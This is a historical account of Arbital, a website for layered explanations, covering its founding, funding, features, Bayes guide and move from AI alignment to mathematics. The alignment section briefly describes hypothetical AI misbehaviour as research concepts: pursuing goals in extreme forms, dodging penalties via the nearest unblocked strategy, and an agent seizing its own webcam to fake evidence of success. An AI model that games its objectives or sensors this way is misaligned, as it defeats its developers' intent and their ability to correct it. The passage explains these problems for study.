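# Arbital in 2015 and 2016: the founding and early build of a website for layered explanations

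## What was Arbital for, and who set it up?

Arbital was a website for explaining difficult subjects, at first AI safety and then mathematics, to readers with different amounts of knowledge. Work on it began in January 2015. Each page explained a single concept, and authors could reuse it in many longer explanations. A reader who wanted to understand Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, would find several versions of the explanation at one address, some more technical than others.

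The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2016) described itself as a Berkeley research nonprofit working on technical questions about AI systems smarter than humans. Alexei Andreev, a programmer looking for a startup to found, built the site. Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018), which he wrote while closing the company, gives the fullest account of how they came to do it. He warned that his dates were fuzzy, but Yudkowsky and two later colleagues reviewed the text, and dated pages from Arbital confirm part of the order of events.

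### One text for every reader

Yudkowsky had been trying to explain complicated subjects since he was fifteen and thought he had failed more often than he had succeeded. He partly blamed the formats he had used, long essays and later series of linked blog posts, because they gave every reader the same text. An explanation of Bayes' rule that suits a computer programmer will lose a high-school student who is good at maths, while one that suits the student will bore a mathematician.

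The natural remedy is to write several versions, but Yudkowsky thought Wikipedia was badly placed to do this. People find a Wikipedia article by typing the obvious name of what they want. This works when each name leads to one article, and keeping the number of articles down is one reason Wikipedia's editors require subjects to be notable. If every article had separate versions for programmers and schoolchildren, the site would be much harder to navigate. Yudkowsky did not consider this a fault, because an encyclopedia works very well for questions like the population of Melbourne, where the same answer serves everyone.

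So explanations that do try to suit their readers are scattered across the web, and a learner has to search for one at the right level. A learner who meets an unfamiliar word clicks a link without knowing where it leads, lands on a page that may be just as hard, and has to search again. Yudkowsky could name only one existing systematic solution, the sequence of college courses in which each textbook assumes all the earlier ones.

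Arbital was meant to have one address for each concept and to offer readers an explanation that suited them once they arrived. A reader who didn't understand a term could bring up a summary of it, switch to a less technical version of the page, or press a button that created a reading path starting from what they already knew.

Andreev (2015), in *Arbital*, explained the same aim by comparing the site with its competitors. He began this description of the site that March and last revised it in August 2016. Wikipedia, MathOverflow and Wolfram MathWorld were good references, he wrote, but hard to learn from for anyone who did not already know the subject. Khan Academy and Better Explained had some great explanations, but outsiders could not add to them. He wanted a site that was open to any author and would work like a personal tutor, skipping what the reader knew and trying another explanation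 when the first one failed. In his opening sentence, he promised intuitive explanations for "everything", with that word struck through and replaced by "math". The subjects to come later included computer science, physics, health and e-sports.

Yudkowsky wanted Arbital to improve online arguments as well as explanations. Wikipedia had settled disputes over easily checked facts, such as the population of Melbourne, and he hoped Arbital would do something similar for the debates that people across the internet kept restarting from the beginning. Each debate would happen once on Arbital, with all its branches written down in one place alongside some indication of who believed what, so that people could consult it later.

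Andreev (2016), in *Arbital: fixing online discussion*, gave the example of whether vitamin D3 is a better supplement than vitamin D2. Anyone who raised the question would find the answer and the reasoning already on the site. He expected Arbital to "settle unresolved questions" just as Wikipedia had settled arguments about facts, but the comparison is strained. Wikipedia's editors can copy the population of Melbourne from a census, while no such source exists for questions on which experts still disagree. A full record of the experts' argument would save people from repeating it without necessarily bringing them to agree.

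Yudkowsky was more guarded. He acknowledged that debate raised large problems the existing site did not address, and he treated explanation as a first step towards it. He reasoned that a site that could give Bayes' rule a single address, and direct readers from there according to how much mathematics they knew, would already have solved part of the problem of gathering scattered arguments in one place. He also thought explanation was worth the effort even if the rest failed. Andreev wrote in the comments under *What's up with Arbital?* (2017) that debate "always seemed like the more important part" to him. He added that he was working on the project because it would help with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and that this had been equally true in 2015.

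### A refusal, then a start

Yudkowsky first pitched the idea to Andreev around the summer of 2014. Andreev understood it only vaguely, as software for mapping knowledge, perhaps a giant mind map without the graphics. He looked into similar earlier projects and found a great many, practically all defunct. Most had been hobbies and some had looked serious, but as far as he could tell none had succeeded. He said no because he could not see how Yudkowsky's would be different.

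Yudkowsky also seems to have known that the project was likely to fail. According to a comment under the postmortem, he originally called it Zanaduu, a play on "Xanadu" and "doomed". Xanadu was Ted Nelson's plan, begun in 1960, for a universal library of linked documents, and programmers have long treated it as the classic example of visionary software that is never delivered.

In early January 2015 Andreev, tired of failing to find a decent startup idea, came back to this one. He still had doubts, but he told himself that given Yudkowsky's track record there was probably something good in it, and that at worst he would make a tool useful only to Yudkowsky, which he didn't consider a bad outcome. Yudkowsky was still interested. He provided the vision and the product design, and Andreev did all the coding.

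Three years later Andreev still approved of taking on a project because someone with good judgement had proposed it, though he wished he had worked harder to understand all of it before committing. He was more critical of the idea that one satisfied user was enough to begin with. The investor Paul Graham had written that a startup may at first build for a single user, but Andreev thought this worked only if that person used the product heavily and resembled the intended later users. Yudkowsky turned out to do neither. Very few people write explanations as long and complex as his, and the closest group Andreev could think of was college textbook authors. This would not have mattered for a private tool, but Andreev's explicit goal was a for-profit consumer startup, and he began with no sense of who its first ten or hundred users would be.

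### The five-part plan

Andreev didn't grasp the entire vision until about the summer of 2015, some six months into the coding. He broke it down into five problems: explanations, debate, notifications, rating and karma. The team would tackle them roughly in that order, with some overlap.

Explanations meant a better Wikipedia, with pages that taught concepts instead of listing facts, and software that arranged those pages into a sequence for each reader. Debate covered blogging and comments, with the aim of keeping discussion good and in one place. Notifications would tell readers about new replies and articles, and tell writers when somebody had commented on their page or proposed an edit. Rating meant working out which pages and comments were good while people tried to game the scores. Andreev thought a proper solution could replace Yelp, the site where customers review restaurants and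 shops. Karma covered how to score users, what a score should allow them to do, and whether standing earned in mathematics should count in art.

The last two items were meant to protect the debates. Andreev wrote in January 2016 that most online communities start with high standards and then get worse. He thought that Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users earn privileges through other people's votes, had held up reasonably well, but he criticized its voting because the people with the lowest standards cast most of the votes and every vote counts equally. Arbital would give expert users more influence within their own subject. He acknowledged that the site had only a basic comment system so far and that everything else on the page was still a plan.

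Later in 2015 Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document on what Arbital was, how it differed from other projects and why the world needed it. He had not published it when Andreev's postmortem appeared in 2018. In the comments on the postmortem, Andreev estimated that the team had built perhaps 15 per cent of what the document described, and that exact instructions for rebuilding that much would take around 200 pages.

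One commenter replied that a 55-page specification should not leave people with almost no understanding of the project. Andreev had already conceded much of this. He wrote that for a long time the team had no good short explanation of what Arbital was, which made it hard to get anyone excited and hard to decide which features should come first. "Arbital will solve that too" became a standing joke. Even in July 2016, the introduction in *More about Arbital* (Andreev and Yudkowsky, 2016) did little more than call it "an ambitious startup project with many moving parts" and list other pages that explained the parts. Andreev still maintained that no other project had come close to the same scope, and that the efforts many people wrote to him about were only superficially similar.

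### The team

For about fifteen months Andreev was the only programmer. Towards the end of 2015 he had some outside help preparing for a private launch to MIRI's staff. The designer Greg Schwartz spent a few sessions with him simplifying the screens, and a friend advised on fonts and colours. Andreev remembered the launch as being at the end of the year, and Arbital's *Easier, better, faster, brighter* (2016), a blog post from the following month, confirms that it was in December.

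Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016, so Rogstad was not there at the start, and sources from the time do not present him as a co-founder. In December 2016 Andreev and Eric B, in *Arbital as single conversational locus*, listed him as one of a team of four, with no special title, and Andreev wrote in his reflections on the company about the drawbacks of being a single founder. The fourth member was Eric Bruylant, who had previously worked with the Wikipedia community. He looked after Arbital's contributors part time, running their chat channel and writing guidelines for writers. The change log of Andreev's description page shows edits by both Rogstad and Bruylant in June 2016, which is consistent with the postmortem's dates but does not prove them.

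Yudkowsky's role is less clear. One chapter of the postmortem is titled "Eliezer and I start Arbital", which makes him sound like a founder. But when a reader asked in the comments what his official role had been, the full answer was "Advisor". Someone then asked whether advisers commonly have so much control over what a founder does, and the answer was "No". Another commenter, who claimed no knowledge of the legal position, believed that Yudkowsky could in practice have ended the project and had the investors' money returned. "Advisor" understates his part in the first year and a half, when he decided what Andreev should build and often how. The team took over those decisions in about August 2016.

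Arbital was not a branch of MIRI either, although outsiders sometimes thought it was. Yudkowsky worked at MIRI as a researcher throughout, and Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016) counts him as one of three researchers on staff at the beginning of 2015. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) covers papers, workshops, talks and hires, and lists Yudkowsky's expository writing on alignment among the organisation's priorities, but does not mention Arbital. According to a reply under *What's up with Arbital?*, the two had very little connection beyond the idea having been Yudkowsky's. In practice the connection was somewhat closer, since MIRI's staff were the first intended users and Andreev expected MIRI to adopt the software if the company failed.

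### The money

Yudkowsky publicly appealed for investors, saying that one programmer could not finish Arbital alone. He could appeal only to accredited investors, people above certain thresholds of income or wealth, because the part of the US JOBS Act of 2012 that would let small companies raise money from the general public had not yet taken effect. He gave his own email address and Andreev's.

In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 in a pre-seed round, a small first investment in a startup that doesn't yet have much to show. A few of the roughly nine investors knew Andreev personally, but most invested because of Yudkowsky. Andreev had given his time to the project for much the same reason. Andreev and Eric B described the investors as individual "angels" from two overlapping circles, the rationalist community, which many members had found through Yudkowsky's writing, and effective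 altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In December they expected the money to last at least another year. Supporting three full-time engineers left little money for paying authors or advertising.

It is unclear how Andreev paid for the nineteen months before the funding round. He names no earlier investor, grant or salary in the postmortem, and there is no other known public record of early funding. He may have lived on savings, but that is a guess.

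Arbital had no income from customers and only a brief plan for getting some. The company would build a valuable product, attract a great many users and then "find a way to monetize the platform", which Andreev and Eric B called the typical course for a consumer startup. A commenter with startup experience told Andreev that he most missed a discussion of money in the postmortem. He also thought the project was a poor match for venture capital, which backs companies with a small chance of becoming enormous, because he doubted that the team had been aiming for a billion-dollar company. He was probably wrong about the team's aim, since the December 2016 page states an ambition to grow "very very large". His main complaint was sound, and Andreev largely accepted it, replying that they had definitely planned to make a lot of money but that the steps from what they were building to earning anything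 were "too indirect / too far".

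## How did Arbital fit an explanation to its reader?

By the end of 2015, Arbital had working summaries and alternative versions of pages, features that other websites could copy fairly easily. Its software also generated a reading path for each reader, which was a more original idea and took far more work.

### Pages, greenlinks and lenses

An Arbital page looked much like any wiki page. It had a title, a text, a one-sentence teaser that the team called its clickbait, and a short permanent code. A web address could contain two of these codes, one for the concept and one for the version on display, as in the address of one of Arbital's own help pages. A writer could therefore send a whole audience to one address, or send a friend to the version that suited them.

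Links between Arbital pages were green. When a reader hovered over one of these greenlinks, a box showed a summary of the linked page. From January 2016 Arbital allowed several summaries for each page, so a page could have both a technical summary and a plain one. Andreev (2015) wrote in *Arbital features* that the box also showed any lenses the page had, and that readers could pick the summary that worked for them. Links to pages that nobody had written yet were red.

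A lens was an alternative version of a page, shown as a tab. In Andreev's example, the main page on derivatives would use limits and full mathematical notation, while a lens would explain the same concept through tangents and many pictures. Arbital encouraged writers to add a lens whenever the existing ones didn't suit some audience, such as people who knew only arithmetic and wanted to understand probability, or mathematicians who found the page on uncountability too wordy and wanted a formal definition. Writers were not supposed to use lenses to disagree, but someone who rejected a page's conclusion about global warming could publish a separate page. Writers with only small improvements were supposed to edit the existing text.

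The team gave writers conflicting advice about the main version, the one that opened first. The guidelines on lenses said it should suit the people most likely to visit, which meant plain language for addition and technical language for partially ordered sets. The authoring guide said the main version was always the most technical one, which contradicts the lens guidelines in the case of addition. Lenses could differ in style as well as difficulty, but Drossbucket's *Examples first* (2017) criticized Arbital for varying the difficulty too much and the style too little.

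### What the reader knew and wanted

With lenses, readers had to work out which version they could follow. Requisites were meant to let the software do some of this. Any page could be a requisite, and authors connected requisites to other pages through two relations, which Arbital defined in its index of help pages. A page *required* a concept if readers needed to know it to understand the page, and *taught* a concept if they could learn it by reading the page. For instance, a page on integrals would require derivatives and teach integrals. Readers could ignore the requirements.

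For each reader, Arbital recorded every requisite as not known, known or wanted, with not known as the default. Readers could mark at the bottom of each page that they understood it, and the site then took this into account on other pages. Readers who followed a path also acquired the requisites that its pages taught. The "wanted" state usually came from a questionnaire and let readers ask for topics beyond the minimum. Arbital relied on readers' own reports, and none of its help pages describes a test, so the record could be wrong if somebody had read an explanation without following it.

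Some requisites were abilities, such as reading algebra or logical notation. One of Arbital's mathematics pages, "Arithmetical hierarchy: If you don't read logic", covered a way of classifying statements about numbers that mathematicians normally write in symbols.

The broadest ability requisites were four levels of mathematical background, Math 0 to Math 3. According to *Arbital math levels* (Eric B and Zeng, 2016), Math 0 readers knew little beyond basic arithmetic, and writers should spare them algebra and "any formula that could look remotely scary". Zeng advised writers to avoid variables and special symbols for these readers where possible. Math 1 readers were "good at math" in the everyday sense, and Math 3 readers could handle the notation of research mathematics.

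Contributors disagreed about where the levels began and ended. One commenter on Arbital objected that Math 0 was defined by a negative, "being actively bad at math", which had come from the questionnaire for the Bayes guide. Another pointed out, in a discussion of Math 3, that one field's standard notation is unfamiliar to mathematicians in others. Someone replied that the site could later have separate scales, such as Calculus 0 to 3 and abstract algebra 0 to 3. Separate scales would have described readers more accurately, but readers would have had to answer more questions before starting.

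The authoring guide told writers to keep the number of requisites down and to use a greenlink for any idea that readers could pick up from a summary. "Requisites aren't proof steps", it explained. They described the least a person had to learn, so a proof could mention a concept without requiring it.

### Text that changed with the reader

Authors could also make the words on a page depend on what the reader knew. Andreev (2016), in *Author's guide to Arbital*, used this feature on the guide itself, and an archived copy shows the markup that readers never saw. One passage begins with this line:

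`%%%!knows-requisite(Author's guide to Arbital: Basics):`

The percent signs mark off the passage, and the exclamation mark means "not". The passage therefore appeared only to readers who, according to their record, didn't yet know the basics, and it offered to take them through the basics. A second passage, with the same condition but no exclamation mark, appeared only to readers who had finished the basics. It invited them to three more guides, on explanations, feedback and advanced features, and each invitation disappeared once the reader had learned what that guide taught.

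The same feature let a mathematics page show a formula to one reader and a sentence to another. Arbital's *Google Maps for knowledge* gives the example of a reader who doesn't read logic and gets text instead of the formulas.

Writers found the markup awkward. When a contributor asked what the percent signs were for, someone replied on Arbital that they were "a totally made up, arbitrary syntax" that had to be removed. The help page for the markup has an entry for conditional text with no instructions under it. Andreev warned in his guide that the feature might change, so anyone who built a page around it risked having to rewrite the page later.

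### From requisites to a path

Arbital used requisites mainly to assemble paths, which were reading sequences generated for each reader. The *Arbital postmortem* places the work on this system around April 2016, but Arbital's announcements show that it began earlier. *Now I am become Life, the protector of worlds*, the announcement of the alpha version at the end of 2015, lists requisites among the existing features. *Some men just want to watch the world learn* announced the generated path in early 2016, before a public launch planned for late April. By the April date, Andreev may have meant the months of revision that followed.

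In its instructions for authors, Arbital described the procedure in five steps:

1. Collect the requisites the reader wants to learn.
2. Remove those the reader already knows.
3. For each one left, find a page that teaches it and add that page to the path.
4. Take the requirements of the added pages and repeat from step 2.
5. Put the pages in an order that teaches every requisite before another page requires it.

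Suppose a reader wanted to learn about integrals. The software found a page that taught them and checked what that page required, which in this example is derivatives. If the reader had marked derivatives as known, the path had just one page. Otherwise the software found a page that taught derivatives, checked what that page required, and continued until it reached things the reader knew. It then put the pages in reverse order, so that derivatives came before integrals. Sometimes two pages each required what the other taught, and the software broke the loop arbitrarily.

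Readers normally saw the result as a plain sequence, but they could switch to a tree that showed why each page was there and what the alternatives were. Authors who disliked the order could add requirements, or override the software by setting a fixed order or insisting on a particular page.

The choice in step 3 is the hardest part to check. When several pages taught the same concept, Arbital picked one with what it called a "somewhat complex scoring function". *Google Maps for knowledge* lists the signals as the page's complexity, its popularity and information supplied by the author. According to the instructions for authors, Arbital chose the page with fewer requirements, other things being equal. How much each signal counted is unknown. Andreev thought in 2018 that the code would probably become open source, but it seems never to have been publicly released.

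As a side effect of the known rule, a page was more likely to be chosen if its author forgot to list its requirements, even though readers would find it harder than the software assumed. The instructions partly acknowledge this by telling an author whose page wasn't chosen to check whether the chosen page is missing a requirement from its list and, if so, to add it.

Arbital also treated two pages that taught the same requisite as interchangeable. This is reasonable for short definitions but doubtful for longer explanations. A page of pictures and a page of proofs may both teach Bayes' rule, yet they leave readers able to do different things. Readers who saw only the pictures will struggle to follow a later page that relies on the proof. Authors could solve this by creating a separate requisite for each kind of understanding, but this would create the long list of requisites that the authoring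 guide told them to avoid.

Some of the uses Arbital advertised were probably only illustrations. *Google Maps for knowledge* describes a programmer learning a new language who goes straight to its syntax for functions, because the site has a record that they already understand functions. It also describes a reader who wants to understand a historical event and is shown the earlier events they need to know about. Arbital officially supported only AI alignment and mathematics when it announced the path, so it had little or no material for either example.

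### One calculation and four routes

The main working demonstration was the Bayes guide, which Yudkowsky wrote to show what the site could do. Its central example, as it appears in Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, is a screening test for an invented disease called Diseasitis. Doctors test 100 patients with a tongue depressor that usually turns black if the patient is sick. It turns black for 18 of the 20 sick patients and 24 of the 80 healthy ones. Only 18 of the 42 patients who test positive, about 43 per cent, are sick, so someone who tests positive is more likely to be healthy, even though the test detects nine out of ten sick patients.

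The same answer comes more quickly from odds. Before the test there is 1 sick patient for every 4 healthy ones. A sick patient is 3 times as likely as a healthy one to blacken the tongue depressor, because 90 per cent of the sick do so and only 30 per cent of the healthy. Multiplying the two ratios gives

(1 : 4) × (3 : 1) = (3 : 4)

or 3 sick patients for every 4 healthy ones among those who test positive. Three out of seven is again about 43 per cent. In general terms, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds.

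A picture of a waterfall shows why the ratios are enough. A red stream of 20 gallons a second and a blue stream of 80 flow over the top, and 90 per cent of the red water and 30 per cent of the blue reach the pool at the bottom. The pool's colour depends only on the ratio of red to blue at the top and the ratio of the two percentages, so doubling both streams or halving both percentages changes the amount of water in the pool but not its colour.

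The guide's start page, preserved as Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, asked readers which of four descriptions fitted them best. Their answer switched each of two "wanted" requisites on or off, one for the different forms of the rule and one for its implications, and the combination determined their route to this material.

| What the reader asked for | Wants the different forms | Wants the implications | Route |
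|---|---|---|---|
| A basic theoretical and practical understanding | No | No | 3 pages |
| The basics at a fast pace, with algebra | Yes | No | 1 fast page |
| The basics and why the rule matters | No | Yes | 8 pages |
| Everything | Yes | Yes | 12 pages |

The three slower routes all began with the same pages on frequency diagrams, the waterfall and the odds form of the rule. The eight-page route added five pages on what the rule implies for science and everyday reasoning, including one on why extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The longest route included all of these and four more pages on other mathematical forms. Twelve pages therefore served three kinds of reader, which was the kind of reuse Arbital was designed for.

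A reader who chose the fast version got everything on one page and in a different order. It gave the odds calculation first, behind a button so that readers could try the problem themselves, and only then the frequencies and the waterfall. A formal proof followed, and then a problem with three hypotheses. A bathtub holds fair coins, coins that land heads 25 per cent of the time and coins that land heads 75 per cent of the time, in the proportions 3 : 2 : 1. Somebody draws a coin at random and throws heads, tails, heads. Multiplying by one set of likelihoods for each throw gives

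(3 : 2 : 1) × (2 : 1 : 3) × (2 : 3 : 1) × (2 : 1 : 3) = (24 : 6 : 9)

so the chance that the coin is fair is 24/39, or about 62 per cent. On the three-page route, readers stopped at the odds form.

Readers could change their first choice of explanation partway through by clicking "Say what?" for a slower one or "Go faster" for a quicker one. This partly made up for the weakness of sorting people by a single question.

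The preserved start page is simpler than the system the authoring guide describes. The guide's questionnaire sorted readers mainly by level, from Math 0 to Math 3, with further questions about subjects such as logic and calculus. Yudkowsky's early outline also distinguished people who already knew conditional probability, or Bayes' rule itself. The surviving version records only what readers want, so somebody who said they read algebra easily got the fast page, but the answer did not mark algebra as known on the rest of the site. An author had also typed the list of pages for each route by hand. The software may still have calculated a path when the reader pressed the start button, but everyone who gave the same answer saw the same list.

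### Too few pages to test on

The team spent months on requisites without settling how they should work. Andreev wrote in the *Arbital postmortem* that it was never clear which kinds of concept and relation the system needed, and that each revision left many edge cases. Yudkowsky was consistently dissatisfied with the results, and some of the fixes became "hacky". The programmers ended up trying to make about 30 pages work together in exactly the right way.

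A system for choosing among explanations needs several explanations of the same subject, preferably by authors who have not coordinated. Few subjects on Arbital had more than one or two. The Bayes guide gave the team a fairly dense group of pages to test features on, but Yudkowsky had written most of it with those features in mind, so its success could not show that the software would work for other people's pages. Andreev concluded that having more pages and authors would have settled many of the questions the team was arguing about, and that the team should have accepted the system as "good enough" and moved on.

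The team's estimates of its overall progress were low throughout. The alpha announcement put the features at "only about 20%" of the plan. Andreev later put the figure at about 15 per cent, measured against Yudkowsky's 55-page document. The announcement did not say what its percentage was based on, so the lower figure does not show that the project had gone backwards. Both figures were rough guesses about the whole plan, including the debate, rating and karma systems, so they do not show how complete the explanation features were.

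### The move to LessWrong

By the early 2020s Arbital's website loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could register or log in. In February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky founded, worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages into the forum's wiki.

LessWrong rebuilt many of the Arbital features that a reader could use on a single page. Lenses returned as tabs, and a link's pop-up preview could again show a choice of summaries. It also brought back red links, likes for pages, and claims that readers could assign a probability to. Arbital had meant lenses mainly for readers with different backgrounds, while LessWrong called them "opinionated tabs" and saw them partly as a way to write a new version of a page without overwriting another author's work.

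LessWrong imported requisites and paths only in a limited, read-only form. Imported pages keep their prerequisites and guides, and LessWrong's copy of *arbital markdown demo* still has the four choices from the Bayes questionnaire, but authors cannot add these features to new pages. Andreev had expected requisites and paths to be the hardest features to transfer. When a LessWrong user asked him in 2018 which features were worth copying, he said that he missed greenlinks and claims most, and that a system for linking pages into a sequence by their requisites "would be hard" to build.

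## What was written on Arbital first, and by whom?

When Arbital released its alpha version at the end of 2015, it had one official subject, value alignment theory. This was the team's original name for AI alignment, the problem of building advanced AI whose goals are good for people. The first users were mostly AI safety researchers from MIRI and from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The team still wanted the site to cover everything, as Wikipedia does, but planned to add one subject at a time. People could write about whatever they liked, but the team would actively support only alignment until the alignment pages were very good and the community around them was growing steadily. Effective altruism would probably come next.

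The first alignment pages were written long before the announcement. Yudkowsky (2015) created the main one, *AI alignment*, on 26 March, less than three months after work on the site began. Andreev created the page describing Arbital four days later. The alignment page probably had another title at first, since the team was still using the term "value alignment theory" that December.

### One concept to a page

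Yudkowsky wrote most of the alignment pages, and Arbital's index of pages by editor lists his name beside nearly all of them. Each page deals with one concept. *Edge instantiation* is about AIs that satisfy a goal in an extreme form. An AI asked to make people happy, for example, might fill the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy. *Nearest unblocked strategy* covers what may happen when programmers try to fix such a problem by penalising the action the AI thinks is best. The AI's next-best action may be the most similar one that escapes the penalty. An AI barred from making people happy with one drug might switch to a close chemical relative.

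Yudkowsky also wrote a glossary, a page of conventions for using words precisely, and a list of standard examples that other pages could refer to. The index credits Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, with *Corrigibility*, on AI systems that let their developers correct or shut them down.

The other large body of alignment writing was *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put 41 posts on Arbital that he had originally published on Medium with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. His account had the code 3 and Yudkowsky's had the code 2, so he was probably one of the first people on the site. The team had asked users in the alpha announcement to bring over relevant material they already had, and Christiano's posts gave the site more expert content. But he had written them as blog posts for another site, so they were not evidence of whether a second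 author would take to writing pages in Arbital's format.

### How to ask an AI for diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* shows how Yudkowsky applied layered explanation to alignment. An ontology here is the set of things that are basic in a model of the world. The problem is how to give an AI a goal about the outside world without knowing how the AI will come to represent that world.

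Yudkowsky chose a simple goal, making as much diamond as possible. He measured diamond by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This avoided any argument about human values but left two difficulties. If the programmers did not know what the universe is ultimately made of, they could not say exactly what a carbon atom is. They might also be unable to find the carbon atoms in the AI's model of the world, because the model's format could change as the AI learned.

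He began with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that might be turning its actions into what it senses. A program that accurately predicts AIXI's webcam images may contain a detailed model of the world, but the programmers can interpret only its predictions and have no general rule for finding the diamonds inside it. Asking for pictures of diamonds wouldn't work either, because AIXI could take control of its webcam and show itself pictures.

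Yudkowsky then restricted the agent to models made of classical atoms, all written in the same format. If carbon is object type 6, a diamond atom is a type-6 object followed by a list of exactly four other type-6 objects, so a short program can count the diamond atoms. He called this agent AIXI-atomic and asked what would happen if someone ran it in the real universe, where atoms have parts.

The agent would see evidence of nuclear and quantum physics but could not adopt either theory. Its simplest remaining explanation would be that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, was simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe containing that computer. Yudkowsky did not think it was obvious what the agent would do in our own universe.

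A sensible person would decide that carbon atoms are "really" nuclei with six protons and go on making diamonds. Yudkowsky called getting an AI to do this the utility rebinding problem, and he had no candidate formula for it. He also argued that rebinding involves value judgements. An agent that has just learned about neutrons must decide whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, as carbon. He compared this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of a person's mental parts.

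Readers could get this argument at several lengths. The teaser was a single question, and a summary of a few sentences introduced the diamond example. A technical tutorial, which LessWrong still hosts, explained why the problem was foreseeable and referred readers to the main page for the research questions. On the main page, Yudkowsky discussed models that use wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and limiting the AI to hypotheses whose contents people could interpret.

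The two long versions were similar in difficulty. The tutorial shares long passages with the main page almost word for word, and Yudkowsky expected its readers to know some value alignment theory already. Researchers could choose between an explanation of the problem and a list of ways to approach it, but newcomers had little to read beyond the summary.

Both versions also contained chemistry errors. The edit history on LessWrong shows that the main page defined diamond by carbon atoms bonded to three others, which describes graphite, until an editor changed the number to four. The tutorial still calls carbon-14 the second most common isotope of carbon, but carbon-13 is more common.

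### From alignment to mathematics

Andreev explained in the *Arbital postmortem* that the team did not expect a site about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, to become generally used or its content to be widely accepted. Mathematics was a safer choice because its results are rarely disputed and far more people could write about them. By 2018 he thought AI safety, and MIRI's research in particular, had gained enough acceptance that this worry no longer applied.

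He said the team turned to mathematics after Rogstad and Zolayvar joined, around April 2016. But Arbital had already made mathematics an official subject in early 2016, in the post that presented the Bayes guide. Both accounts can be true if the team added mathematics then and made it the main subject over the following months. By 8 August, when Andreev last revised his description of Arbital as the place for "crowdsourced, intuitive math explanations", mathematics had completely taken the role that the team once expected to give to effective altruism.

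### Logarithms as length

Soares's *Introductory guide to logarithms* (2016), which he began on 27 May, was the most substantial guide after the one on Bayes' rule. He complained in it that schools often mention logarithms but rarely explain the reason for them. He treated a logarithm as a measure of how long a number is when written down. The number 139 has three digits, but its base-10 logarithm is only about 2.14, because it makes little use of the third digit.

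On this measure, a number two and a half digits long is about 316, not 500. Soares, under his username So8res, explained why in *Logarithm*, the main page on the subject. Multiplying by 10 adds one digit, and multiplying by √10 adds half a digit because doing it twice is the same as multiplying by 10. So a number two and a half digits long is 10 × 10 × √10.

The guide had nine pages, one of which priced digits by the information they store. If a two-sided coin is worth $1, a wheel with ten digits is worth between $3.32 and $3.33, because 10 is about 2 to the power 3.32.

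Rogstad helped edit the guide by commenting on it. Soares had told readers that it was fine if the idea did not make sense yet, and Rogstad objected, "I was told this is a site where things make sense!" He suggested including the reader's likely protest, that 139 plainly has three digits, and the finished page includes it. Soares also removed two phrases that Rogstad wanted to cut.

Andreev hoped that a steady supply of guides this good would slowly build an audience for the site. But the guides took a long time to write, and few people had both the ability and the time to do it for free.

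### Algebra, order and an unfinished project

The mathematics pages had many more authors than the alignment pages. Arbital's indexes list more than twenty names beside the mathematics pages, but do not sort pages by subject, so they give no count for each domain. Patrick Stevens wrote much of the material on group theory, the study of symmetry, and pages on adding fractions for Math 0 readers. Kevin Clancy wrote explanations and exercises on order theory, which deals with relations such as "is a subset of". Mark Chimes introduced cyclic groups to Math 0 readers by comparing them to a clock.

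In *What's up with Arbital?*, Andreev singled out the abstract algebra pages as decent. Many pages still lacked the intuitive versions that were supposed to make Arbital different, and Soares created a label for pages that had only a technical introduction.

In August 2016 the team tried organising writers around shared projects. In *Project proposal*, Stevens (2016) suggested an introduction to universal properties, an idea from category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the relations between them. A universal property identifies an object by how it relates to all the others. For example, the empty set is the only set with exactly one function from it to every set.

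Stevens planned nine steps. After the empty set, he would treat the product and the disjoint union of two sets the same way, then turn to the natural numbers, drawing an arrow from one number to another whenever the first divides the second. With these arrows, the property that describes a product of sets describes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the one for a disjoint union describes their least common multiple. For 12 and 18, these are 6 and 36. The example shows how one definition can apply to two apparently unrelated subjects.

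The next day, Rogstad (2016) turned the steps into a list of linked pages in *Project outline*. The team would feature its chosen project on the front page and follow its progress as red links became short drafts and then fuller pages. Rogstad last revised the outline on 31 December, and apparently nobody had written the closing page by then.

### Finding writers

The team approached individuals and some online forums, held a writing party and ran a Slack channel for contributors. Yudkowsky promoted the site on Facebook. Andreev advised new authors to choose something they would be excited to explain, such as why *e* is about 2.718. Those without a favourite subject could fill in a red link from the front page's list of most wanted pages, though one person who followed Andreev's link could not find the list.

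Any logged-in user could create a page, but it stayed out of the mathematics domain until the author submitted it. Reviewers then read it, usually asked for changes, and made it public once they accepted it. People who had suggested a few good edits gained trusted status and could edit most pages directly, though a reviewer still checked their edits. Bruylant also set up quality grades, from C-Class for substantial but uneven pages to A-Class for essentially complete ones. These rules protected readers from bad explanations, but new authors had to wait for any sign that someone had read their work.

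At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regular contributors who wrote a few pages each week. They wanted explanations for themselves and their friends, and they enjoyed each other's company on Slack. Andreev thought this was far too few contributors, and the team did not know how to find more.

### Why so few?

People were enthusiastic when the team described a site full of intuitive mathematics. It took Andreev some time to realise that nearly all wanted to read the explanations and almost none would write them. Writers also wanted readers, who would not come until there was something good to read.

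The most detailed explanation came from a mathematician whom Rogstad had approached in 2016. His comment under the *Arbital postmortem* is unsigned in the archived copy, but a later reply under the name Qiaochu Yuan discusses the same complaints. Yuan remembered making only a few small edits. Arbital's index credits him with four pages, including examples and exercises on groups, so he had probably forgotten some of his work.

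Yuan compared Arbital with Math StackExchange, where he found answering questions almost too addictive. A question there supplies a topic and a particular person to explain it to, and the answer quickly brings thanks and votes. He expected writing for Arbital to be more like writing for Wikipedia. He would have to choose the topic himself, would not know whom he was helping, and would get little credit. Andreev had written something similar in 2017, that answering a question takes little time and earns instant credit, while writing an explanation takes a long time and earns much less.

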